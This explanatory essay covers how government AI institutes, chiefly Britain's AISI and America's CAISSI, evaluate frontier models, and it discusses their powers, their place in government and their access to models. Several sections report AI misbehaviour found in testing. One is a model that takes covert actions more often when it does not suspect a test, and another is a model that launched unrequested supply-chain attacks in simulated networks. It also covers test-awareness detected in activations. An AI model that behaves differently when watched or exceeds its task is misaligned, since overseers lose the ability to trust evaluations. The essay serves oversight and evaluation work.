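# A government AI institute as the national and international hub for frontier model evaluation

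## What an evaluation hub is and why one was proposed

An evaluation hub for frontier AI is a public body that guides the testing of the most capable AI models and connects the groups that run the tests or need the results. The companies that build these models test them, as do specialist firms, academics and some governments. Regulators of banking, medicines or energy may need the results but lack the staff to produce them. A hub may also run tests itself, as the best-known example, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), does. The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Three weeks earlier, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, had recommended that the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, become a national and international hub for the whole field.

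### Models, evaluations and assurance

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft letters, so nobody can list and test all its uses before release. Models lose the label as the technology advances, and one that counted as frontier in 2023 no longer does. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set out the institute's task, acknowledges that people dispute the term. It also puts in scope some narrower systems, built for one job, that have a high potential for harm.

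An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, testers might measure how far the model can break into a practice computer network, count how often it lies when a lie would help with its task, or try to talk it into giving instructions it should refuse. In a comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Apollo Research distinguished two methods that people often confuse. In red-teaming, testers search for a capability by trying everything they can think of to bring it out. One success proves that the capability exists but doesn't show how often it would appear in ordinary use. Benchmarking runs the model on a chosen range of inputs to estimate how often it behaves in a certain way.

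Both methods share a weakness. When testers find nothing, either the model lacks the ability or the test was too poor to reveal it, and the two cases look the same from outside. The results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the effort, tools and computing time that testers put into bringing out a model's full ability. The UK government therefore stated in the institute's founding paper that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and that the institute would not declare any system "safe".

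Assurance is broader than evaluation. It means checking an AI system or a developer's safety claims and reporting the result so that others can rely on it. Suppose a company reports that its model refuses dangerous requests 99 times in 100. An evaluation can check that figure. An assurance provider would also check whether the company released the version it tested, who wrote the requests, and whether anyone with the authority to delay the release saw the result. Third-party evaluators (organisations outside both the developer and government, such as Apollo) sell or donate parts of this work.

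### What sets a hub apart

Suppose a testing laboratory finds that a new model can guide an untrained person through an attack on a hospital's computers. An auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety procedures and whether its published claims are accurate. A standards body writes the method that all such tests should follow, so that results from different laboratories are comparable. A regulator can order the company to act and penalize it if it doesn't. The hub's job is to ensure that a competent team runs the test, that the health regulator gets the result in a form it can use, that the developer learns what to fix, and that allied governments whose hospitals are exposed to the same model are warned.

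One institution can do several of these jobs. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found three functions in each: research, work on standards, and cooperation. Cooperation, the hub function, means acting as a bridge between governments, industry and society. The balance among the three varied a good deal. The British institute had published substantial evaluations by then, while Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on other institutes' tests, so a body can take part in this work with little or no laboratory capacity of its own. The European Union's AI Office combines still more roles, since it enforces the EU's AI law, has a unit for AI safety, and represents the EU among the institutes.

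Some of a hub's roles combine more easily than others. Testing and coordinating go well together, since people who have never run an evaluation will struggle to judge one. Writing guidance follows from testing, though critics cited by Araujo and colleagues worry that it duplicates the work of existing standards bodies. It is harder to defend having one institution audit companies and also decide which other auditors are fit to practise, because it would be judging its own rivals. Giving the hub a regulator's powers would completely change how companies deal with it, and whether to do so depends on its legal basis and its place in government.

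### Apollo Research's proposal

The Taskforce was four months old as a working team when, on 11 October 2023, Apollo published the advice it had sent there. Apollo Research's *Recommendations for the next stages of the Frontier AI Taskforce* began from a shortage. Companies look to regulators for guidelines and technical standards, but governments often lack the expertise to write them and lean on outsiders. The Taskforce had technical staff as well as the backing of the state, which Apollo considered a rare position. It recommended that the Taskforce grow into a regulator, in five steps:

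1. Act as a hub for the young field of evaluations, nationally and internationally.
2. Fund outside researchers, with grants for open-ended work and contracts for narrow questions, such as how to test a model's hacking ability.
3. Give the government technical advice, with a legal duty on ministers to respond, either with a plan for carrying it out or with reasons for rejecting it. Apollo took the model from the Climate Change Act 2008.
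4. Carry out reviews and inspections of frontier models, first in areas that need the state behind them, such as biosecurity.
5. License private actors on the government's behalf, if a licensing scheme ever came into being. The phrase most naturally means the developers of frontier models, though it is loose enough to include the firms that test them.

Apollo also recommended that the Taskforce concentrate on national security and on risks to whole systems, such as failures in energy or communications. It wanted powers to intervene in these areas: a confidential process for halting the publication of strategically sensitive information, and plans made with the intelligence services for emergencies such as the illegal spread of a model.

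Apollo gave the hub step only a short paragraph, but it covers three jobs. The first is to coordinate companies, regulators and sector experts on sensitive work. A biologist may know which laboratory steps are hard for a novice, the company has the model, and the regulator knows which controls already exist. None of them can assess the risk alone, and some of what they know is secret or commercially valuable, so coordinating them depends on introductions, security clearances and confidentiality terms as much as on science.

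The second job is to "foster and oversee" a stronger British assurance ecosystem. A body that fosters evaluators, by helping them get into business with money, tools and contracts, will want many of them to succeed. This can conflict with overseeing them, which means finding out which ones do poor work and saying so. Apollo did not explain how one institution should handle both.

The third is to advise foreign governments and support their evaluation efforts, with the Taskforce as "leader and primary resource". This part depends most on the consent of others. The British government can appoint a coordinator for its own regulators, but other countries will treat a British body as their primary resource only while it knows more than they do and shares what it knows.

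Apollo had an interest in these proposals. In the recommendations it described itself as an independent third-party evaluator, especially concerned with models that appear to share their developers' aims but do not, and in its comment to the American standards institute it called itself a start-up. Apollo might receive grants and contracts for outside research, and government support for an assurance market would expand the market it works in. Oversight could also burden Apollo, or protect it from cheaper and worse competitors. This interest is a reason to check its argument against evidence from elsewhere. In its American comment, Apollo cited the official investigations of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which found problems with how much of the safety checking had in effect been handed to the manufacturer. It added that developers who know a tester's methods may unintentionally build a model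 that passes the test but still has the fault. These are good reasons for testers to be independent of the developer, but they do not settle whether the testers should be private firms or civil servants, or show by themselves that a hub is needed.

### From Taskforce to institute

The British government was already doing some of the work of a hub. It had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a "neutral third party" must develop the evaluations, since companies would otherwise be assessing their own models. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, recalled that when he arrived in June, the responsible department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Eleven weeks later he had a small team and had signed up outside partners,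 including ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits.

On 2 November 2023, at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. He promised what the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* called a "global hub on AI safety", and announced partnerships with the new American institute and with Singapore. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind welcomed the institute. The trade publication UKAuthority reported that governments at the summit also agreed to build public capacity for testing, to share results with other countries where relevant, and eventually to work towards shared standards. Apollo's text appeared only 22 days before the launch, so its recommendations probably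 reflected an idea already circulating in Whitehall rather than serving as the institute's blueprint.

The founding paper gave the institute three functions: to develop and run evaluations, drive basic research on AI safety, and help information move between government, companies, academics, the public and other countries. The evaluations were to cover misuse by criminals or hostile states, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and the risk of people losing control of a system. The UK government justified the third function much as Apollo had. Developers had no clear channel for telling the government what they knew, and competition law and trade secrets limited what they could tell each other, so the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary". Ministers also argued that the state should run some of the tests because evaluations that bear on national security require secret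 knowledge that only governments hold.

Set against Apollo's five steps, the institute at its launch was a hub and a laboratory with very little authority.

| Apollo's step | What the institute received in November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Act as a hub | Voluntary channels for sharing information; a brief to support private evaluators, without power over them |
| Fund outside research | A brief to support neglected research and to convene outside researchers |
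| Give technical advice | A role in informing policy; no duty on ministers to respond |
| Review and inspect | Tests on models that companies agree to share; no right of inspection |
| License private actors | Nothing; the institute is "not a regulator" and takes no release decisions |

A year on, the AI Safety Institute wrote that there had been no playbook for such a body, and ministers have since revised its task. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it a team on criminal misuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said that security had been its focus from the start. Those statements are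 somewhat at odds with the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and discrimination among the subjects for early evaluations. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister broke up the department that housed the institute, and the Cabinet Office took over responsibility for the institute, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

### Counting the arrangements

The basic case for a hub is that it reduces the number of separate arrangements between companies, regulators and foreign institutes. An example with assumed but plausible numbers has six companies with frontier models, ten sector regulators and nine foreign institutes. If every company deals separately with every regulator and every institute, they need 6 × (10 + 9) = 114 arrangements, each with its own confidentiality terms, secure access to the model and staff who must understand the answers. If everyone deals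 with a hub instead, each party needs one arrangement, for a total of 6 + 10 + 9 = 25. The gap widens as the field grows, because a seventh company adds 19 arrangements without a hub and one with it. If the regulators also want to compare notes with the foreign institutes, they need another 90 arrangements without a hub, while the total with a hub stays at 25.

The calculation favors the hub because it assumes that when a company shares something with the hub, the company also agrees to let the hub pass it on. If each company wants to approve each recipient, negotiators still have to settle 114 questions, now through an intermediary. The 25 arrangements are also more demanding than the ones they replace, since an agreement with a company has to serve 19 different recipients.

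In another respect, the calculation understates the case for a hub, because nobody would sign 114 agreements. A company would deal only with the few governments that matter most to its business, and a small regulator would not hire a team of machine-learning engineers to read one report a year. Without a hub, a few pairs of companies and governments would realistically work together well, and many would have no agreement.

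The main drawback of a hub is that everyone comes to depend on one body, first of all for access to models. In the example, a company that stops sharing its models with the hub cuts off 19 recipients at once. Something close to this happened in September 2026. Citing Politico, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* described a White House request that the two companies withhold their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said only certain US organisations could use. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that his staff had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access was restored after 17 days, and stresses that AISI has no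 legal power to make companies share anything. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Separate arrangements would not necessarily have done better, because a government that can ask its companies to keep a model from one foreign tester can also ask them to keep it from nine.

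Dependence on the hub's competence is less visible and may matter more. Suppose a good team has a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous ability in a model. If all regulators and governments rely on that team, they all miss the ability one time in five. With three teams whose errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than one in a hundred. Real teams read the same papers and use the same software, so their errors overlap and the true chance is between those two figures. Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing framework, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note with approval. It saves a newcomer months of work, but it could also spread one team's mistake to many results. Apollo Research argued that more independent red-teamers would bring more and newer methods. This favours a hub that arranges for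 several teams to test a model over one that does all the testing itself and circulates the results.

Finally, everyone who uses the hub's evaluations relies on its independence. An institute that depends on companies for voluntary access has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and Araujo and colleagues report criticism that closeness to industry, though productive, might affect an institute's impartiality. They also think that being part of government helped protect the institutes from capture by particular interests. But a government body answers to ministers, and the 2025 renaming is a small example of the consequences. After a minister's speech in Munich, any regulator that had relied on the institute for tests of biased outputs had to find them elsewhere.

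## Choosing the hub's powers and its place in government

How easily ministers can redirect a hub depends on two decisions that a government can make separately. The first is what the hub may order companies to do, which could range from nothing to stopping a release. The second is where the hub sits in government, which determines who appoints its director, pays its staff and approves its publications. The British and American institutes have no powers over companies and differ mainly in their funding and their place in government.

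### The designs in use

AISI is an expert body inside a ministry, with no statute of its own. Since July 2026 it has been part of the Cabinet Office, which the UK government also put in charge of AI strategy and of AI adoption in the public sector. A new AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 body of nearly the same name, drives overall strategy from the office of the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attends cabinet and holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. At the end of November, AISI's two directors published a warning to the Prime Minister on the institute's website, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The page still placed AISI in the department that Burnham had abolished.

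The American institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and does not regulate. In November 2026 Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. That implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI, which fits an older figure. *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper that the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, wrote with people from industry, universities and civil society, gave AISI's funding as £400 million to the end of the decade. Spread evenly over six or seven years, that is £57 million to £67 million a year, or about $76 million to $89 million at the mid-2026 exchange rate.

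The institutes in Japan, France and India are coordinators that draw on existing ministries and laboratories. Japan's institute sits inside a public agency for information technology, and a council of ministries guides it. France's institute, INESIA, has no legal identity of its own. The Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it, and its members, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computing research institute Inria, do the technical work. India's institute runs from the IT ministry's AI programme and relies on universities and research institutes.

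A hub that coordinates existing laboratories can start quickly. It is also hard for a minister to dismantle, because the laboratories would carry on without it. But each laboratory answers first to its own ministry. If a cybersecurity agency needs its best people to respond to an attack on the tax office, the hub can't make the agency lend them for a model test.

Since June 2026, the United States has also had a process under Executive Order 14409 in which security agencies assess models' hacking ability. It runs alongside CAISI, which has only a small role in it.

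| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | Order 14409 process (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Cabinet Office | Commerce Department, through NIST | Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments |
| Money | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | Existing agency budgets |
| Who is in charge | Two directors, under the AI minister | NIST's head, as acting director; staff also report informally to a White House office | The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify |
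| Power to stop a release | None | None | None; companies take part voluntarily |
| Publication | At the discretion of AISI and ministers | Stopped in 2026 | Benchmarks are classified |

### Whether the hub should become the regulator

Apollo wanted the British hub to grow into a body that inspects frontier models and perhaps licenses developers. Three years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, proposed a different remedy for the same lack of authority. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British safeguards. For example, nobody has defined which risks are acceptable, nobody is required to verify companies' safety claims independently, and no public body can halt a deployment. The committee calls AISI's work invaluable, but points out that under a voluntary system nothing has to happen when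 AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

The committee would divide the work between ministers, AISI and a new regulator, according to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology law. Ministers would decide how much risk the country accepts, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply technical evidence. The regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the limits. It could require independent verification of a company's claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a deployment, and suspend a service already running. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session to set this up.

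Suppose AISI finds that an unreleased model can take over a hospital network without help. Under the committee's plan, AISI would report the finding to the regulator. The regulator would compare it with the limit ministers have set and order a delay, which the company could challenge. Under Apollo's plan, one institution would both run the test and order the delay.

Other politicians want neither. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, the former Conservative minister Lord Harper opposed a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wanted existing regulators to apply shared principles, balanced against their duties on growth, and he named AISI as something Britain does well. This would avoid building a new institution, but the Tony Blair Institute found in 2024 that many existing regulators lacked the money, powers and expertise to deal with AI, and that the government had given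 them £10 million to build up their skills, a fortieth of AISI's funding. A medicines regulator also has little say over a general-purpose model before anyone uses it in medicine. The government has not chosen. Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair in September that the government was still considering the full range of possible interventions.

Apollo's plan has the advantage on expertise. Few people can run these tests, and the committee says that AISI's work depends on its access to talent. A separate regulator would have to hire from the same small pool, probably from AISI, or rely on lawyers and inspectors who can't tell a strong finding from a weak one. But converting AISI into a regulator could also lose staff. Ian Hogarth, who now chairs AISI, warned after the July reorganisation that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, as Raconteur reported. Researchers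 who joined to run experiments may not want to prepare enforcement cases. The committee's regulator would also need fewer specialists than AISI has, since it could make developers obtain independent verification and concentrate on judging the results.

The usual argument against Apollo's plan is that AISI would lose companies' trust. The Tony Blair Institute wrote that AISI "should not become a regulator", because that would undermine its position as a trusted technical body and its productive relationship with industry. In a May 2026 parliamentary debate recorded by Westminster Brief, the government said AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic with its Mythos model. The government was praising its own institute, but its reply suggests that a body without powers can achieve a lot through goodwill. The limits of goodwill became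 clear in September, when the White House asked companies to withhold their newest models from AISI, a request that had little to do with what the companies thought of AISI.

Keeping the regulator separate would also protect trust less than its supporters expect. Once AISI's evidence can lead to a ban, a company's lawyers will prepare for meetings with AISI much as they would for meetings with the regulator. To preserve informal exchanges, the law would have to specify what AISI must pass on to the regulator. For example, AISI might have to report any model capability above the limit set by ministers, but be free to keep an engineer's tentative concern confidential.

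The committee's plan is clearly better on conflict of roles. If a single institution both tests and approves a model, and later discovers that its test missed something, it can't admit the mistake without admitting that it failed as a regulator. A separate regulator can ask for the test to be repeated, or ask someone else to run it. But the separation helps only if the regulator knows enough to disagree with AISI, because a regulator that approves whatever AISI sends it would add little more than an extra step.

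Both plans need new law before anyone can ban a deployment, so neither would be fast. In 2024, according to the Tony Blair Institute, the government was drafting a bill to make companies' voluntary commitments binding and was expected to turn AISI into an arm's-length body. In November 2026 the committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Waiting for Parliament has already taken longer than setting up AISI did. Once a law passed, Apollo's plan would be quicker, because AISI already has staff and working relations with the companies, while a new regulator would have to recruit staff and build those relations. The Tony Blair Institute mentions the possibility of giving ministers interim powers until a regulator exists. A minister could then delay a release on AISI's evidence, but might also be under pressure to attract AI companies to Britain.

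The committee's division looks better overall, mainly because a regulator should be able to question the tests it relies on. But it would take longer to build, and it would fail if AISI couldn't give the regulator evidence that embarrassed ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's answer was to make AISI independent by statute, with operational freedom and limited political control. It warns that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, became less effective because it never gained the independence it was meant to have. It suggests the National Data Guardian as a better model. The Guardian is independent of the health department by law and issues guidance on health data, while a separate regulator enforces the rules. Since 2024, AISI has instead moved closer to the Prime Minister.

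### Assessment led by security agencies

The United States has given the most sensitive part of the work to its security services. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the military's signals intelligence agency, and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified benchmarks of what AI models can do in hacking. They also settle the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
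2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that definition. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, under terms that protect its secrets.
4. The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

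The order says it must not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only one of the parties the lead agencies must consult. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. So the order set up a second channel to the same companies and gave the existing evaluation centre a minor role.

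The NSA has the secret knowledge these tests need, and it is hard to train a model to do well on classified benchmarks. But the process covers only hacking, so a model whose knowledge of biology made it dangerous could fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service adds that major developers may decline to take part, that officials may define covered models too narrowly, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. The order provides no funding of its own, and a large collection of model details and threat data on government computers would attract attackers. The scheme may also be less voluntary than it looks. The Service also notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and companies will take that into account when deciding whether to cooperate.

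*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal by Mingyan Liu published by the Federation of American Scientists, criticizes the director's two roles. It argues that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. For example, if the benchmark tested attacks on office networks but not on the control systems of power stations, a model that excelled only at attacking power stations would score below the threshold. The director would rule that the model was not covered, and outsiders could not notice the omission because the benchmark is secret. The order does divide the design of the benchmark among three departments, so the director does not write the standard alone. However, every party to the decision is still inside the government, and the definition of a covered model is not public.

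Liu would have federally funded research and development centres assess the models, while the cleared agencies would keep the final decision. These centres are non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. She names MITRE's national security centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because a power company currently can't find out how to qualify.

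She concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable. Time could be the harder problem if the assessment has to fit into the 30 days. The centres would also be more independent of the companies than of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them and already pays them. A laboratory in that position can still catch a technical mistake, and its engineers would have professional reasons to report one. But it is less likely to tell an important customer publicly that the whole benchmark is badly designed.

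### CAISSI's troubles in 2026

CAISI lost much of its standing in 2026, although it kept its formal place at NIST. According to the Associated Press, the director who started in April lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. OpenAI had by then asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that companies do not always prefer a weak evaluator.

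Control moved towards the White House over the same months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to have three senior CAISSI officials report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, later told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been instructed to report informally to a White House office.

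Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press reported no case of this, and the evidence doesn't show why publication stopped. Political pressure could explain it, but so could the loss of two directors at a centre with a budget of $10 million a year. The new informal reporting line leaves no public record of who approved a report or held it back, so outsiders can't distinguish interference from a shortage of staff.

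Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. Order 14409 lends some support to this view. It requires the NSA's director to consult the National Cyber Director, Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Kratsios, before deciding which models are covered. Officials who report to those two men could have more influence on the decision than they had at a standards agency that the order barely mentions. If that happens, the centre may gain influence over secret decisions while the public and other regulators learn less from it.

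CAISSI also has to compete for attention with the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Trump gave it 120 days to report to him and his chief of staff on AI risks and on standards for advanced models. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its vice-chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none comes from the Commerce Department. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told Associated Press that such appointments treat model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

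Closeness has so far had a different effect in Britain. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would keep advising both AISI and the new Taskforce. In late November, AISI's directors wrote to Burnham that current safety techniques have serious limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham asked them to publish the letter, and he announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

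AISI had eight times CAISSI's budget and a Prime Minister who wanted the warning heard, but no law guarantees either. A statute could protect AISI under a less receptive Prime Minister by fixing the director's term and requiring a public summary of each evaluation within a set time, with a note wherever officials had removed something for security reasons.

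## Getting access to models from the companies

A statute could protect AISI from ministers, but it would not give AISI models to test. Britain has no major frontier developer, so AISI relies on what foreign companies agree to share and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. What it can conclude about a model depends on what the company shares and how early.

### What a hub has to ask for

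A hub needs several weeks' notice of a release to adapt its software, reserve computers and find outside specialists, such as biologists with security clearances, who are rarely free at short notice. If a company offers a model ten working days before launch, and the hub spends two days connecting to it, five running the tests and two reading the records, only one day remains to repeat a suspicious result, tell the company and wait for a fix. But companies keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so a hub with earlier access may test something the public never receives. A sensible compromise is to test an early version in depth and repeat the most important tests on the final one.

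Testers also need to be able to use a model enough to measure its abilities accurately. AISI found that raising the cap on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured ability, so a company that limits how many requests testers can send may make its model look weaker than it is.

The hub should also ask for internal documents, such as the company's own test results, a description of the training and staff reports of odd behaviour by the model. If the company trained the model on exercises much like the hub's tests, a high score may reflect practice more than general ability, and testers can't find out about that training by questioning the model.

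The remaining requests concern the model itself, and they differ a good deal in what they allow a tester to conclude.

| What the tester receives | What the tester can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The version the public will get | What users can obtain from it, and whether the safeguards hold against the tester's attacks | What the model could do if someone defeated the safeguards |
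| A version with safeguards off or reduced | The model's underlying abilities and tendencies | How easily an attacker could reach them in practice |
| Raw reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before it answers) | Whether the model wrote that it suspected a test or planned to deceive | Anything the model did not write down |
| Permission to edit the traces or train the model further | Whether suspecting a test changes its behaviour, and whether training brings out a hidden ability | Whether the altered model still behaves like the original |
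| Activations (the internal numbers a model computes as it produces an answer) | Signs that it recognises a test without writing so | How far to trust the tools that interpret the numbers |

### Testing with the safeguards off

For its September 2026 results, AISI tested a version of GPT-6 Astra without some of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI normally runs the model with cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking activity. AISI switched these off and ran the model in simulated networks to measure how often it would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the victims rely on, when nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside the task.

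Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These figures describe an unfiltered model in a simulation. A hospital can't use them to estimate how often the public version would do the same, because the classifiers might have stopped many runs partway. But AISI would have learned less about the model with the classifiers on. It couldn't have told from a blocked attempt whether the attack would have worked, and someone who steals the model or gets around its filter won't face the same block.

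A hub needs access to a model both with and without its filter to estimate the risk to the public. Suppose the model without its filter succeeds at a dangerous task in 30% of attempts, and the filter stops 95% of attempts. Then 1.5% of attempts succeed, and an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the company notices and closes the account. A tester with only the public version might make 20 attempts, see none succeed, and not know whether the model had failed at the task or the filter had stopped it.

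### Apollo's case for deeper access

Switching off the safeguards doesn't help if the model behaves well because it suspects a test. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), by Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI, argues that this problem now affects any test for deception or loss of control. Several companies have reported that their models wrote in their reasoning traces that they might be in a test. If such a model is also capable of deception, it could behave well for testers and differently for customers.

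Apollo's best evidence is an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the company's o3 model. The researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions before and after they edited its reasoning. When they removed the passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who could only send o3 questions and read its answers would have seen the 13.2% rate but could not have edited the reasoning to find the higher one.

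Models may also recognise a test without writing it down. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned such a suspicion in only 0.8%. With a newer tool that translates activations into text, Anthropic found signs in 16% of cases where the model had never mentioned it. These percentages are less certain than the o3 result, because nobody has an independent record of what the model recognised, and a tool could react to text that merely resembles an exam. The o3 experiment is much better evidence that test awareness matters, because it changed one thing and measured the effect on behaviour.

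Apollo concludes that testers should always assume that a model recognises the test and that this affects the result. This is a reasonable precaution because testers without deeper access can't measure how often it happens, though the figures don't show that it always does. OpenAI similarly acknowledged, in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

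Apollo wants outside evaluators to receive, at a minimum, raw reasoning traces, permission to train the model further, versions with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools and the model's activations. It also wants them to be able to use any method the company has for suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo further proposes parity, which would give outside testers whatever kind of access the company's own testers had, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works as well. Parity is the most useful of these proposals for a hub, since an agreement can include it without anyone having to predict which methods will matter in two years. But parity would not require a company to give outsiders access to its model's activations if the company never examined them itself.

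Apollo Research's argument is mainly about deception and loss of control. To find out whether a model can help a novice grow a virus, the hub will usually learn more from having a good biologist test a version with the safeguards off than from studying activations. Apollo has since also argued for evaluators who work inside the companies.

Deeper access creates its own security risks. In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, discussed a framework developed by about 40 specialists. According to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, the specialists rated each kind of access as low, medium or high risk for stolen login details, leaks of commercial information and malicious use, and paired the risks with precautions such as dividing duties among staff and monitoring testers. Participants agreed that ordinary access through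 a company's programming interface is no longer enough for the most advanced models. They also noted that the field has no shared definition of access, so two companies can both promise "full access" and deliver different things.

### What a voluntary agreement has to settle

AISI deals with each company separately. It expanded its work with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The parties to any such agreement have to settle five questions.

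An unreleased model's abilities and launch date are worth money to competitors and investors, so a company will want the hub to agree to broad confidentiality. The hub needs an exception that lets it warn people about dangers. If testers learn that a model has found a flaw in the software that runs the country's water pumps, they must be able to warn the water companies without first negotiating with the developer's lawyers.

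If the company hosts the model and testers connect remotely, the company keeps control of the files needed to copy it. But it can also see the testers' questions, which is a problem when those contain secret knowledge about weapons. If the hub runs the model on its own machines, it can keep its questions private but becomes a target for thieves. Apollo suggests isolated facilities for the most sensitive work. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Keeping copies in government buildings would give such a state more places to steal them from.

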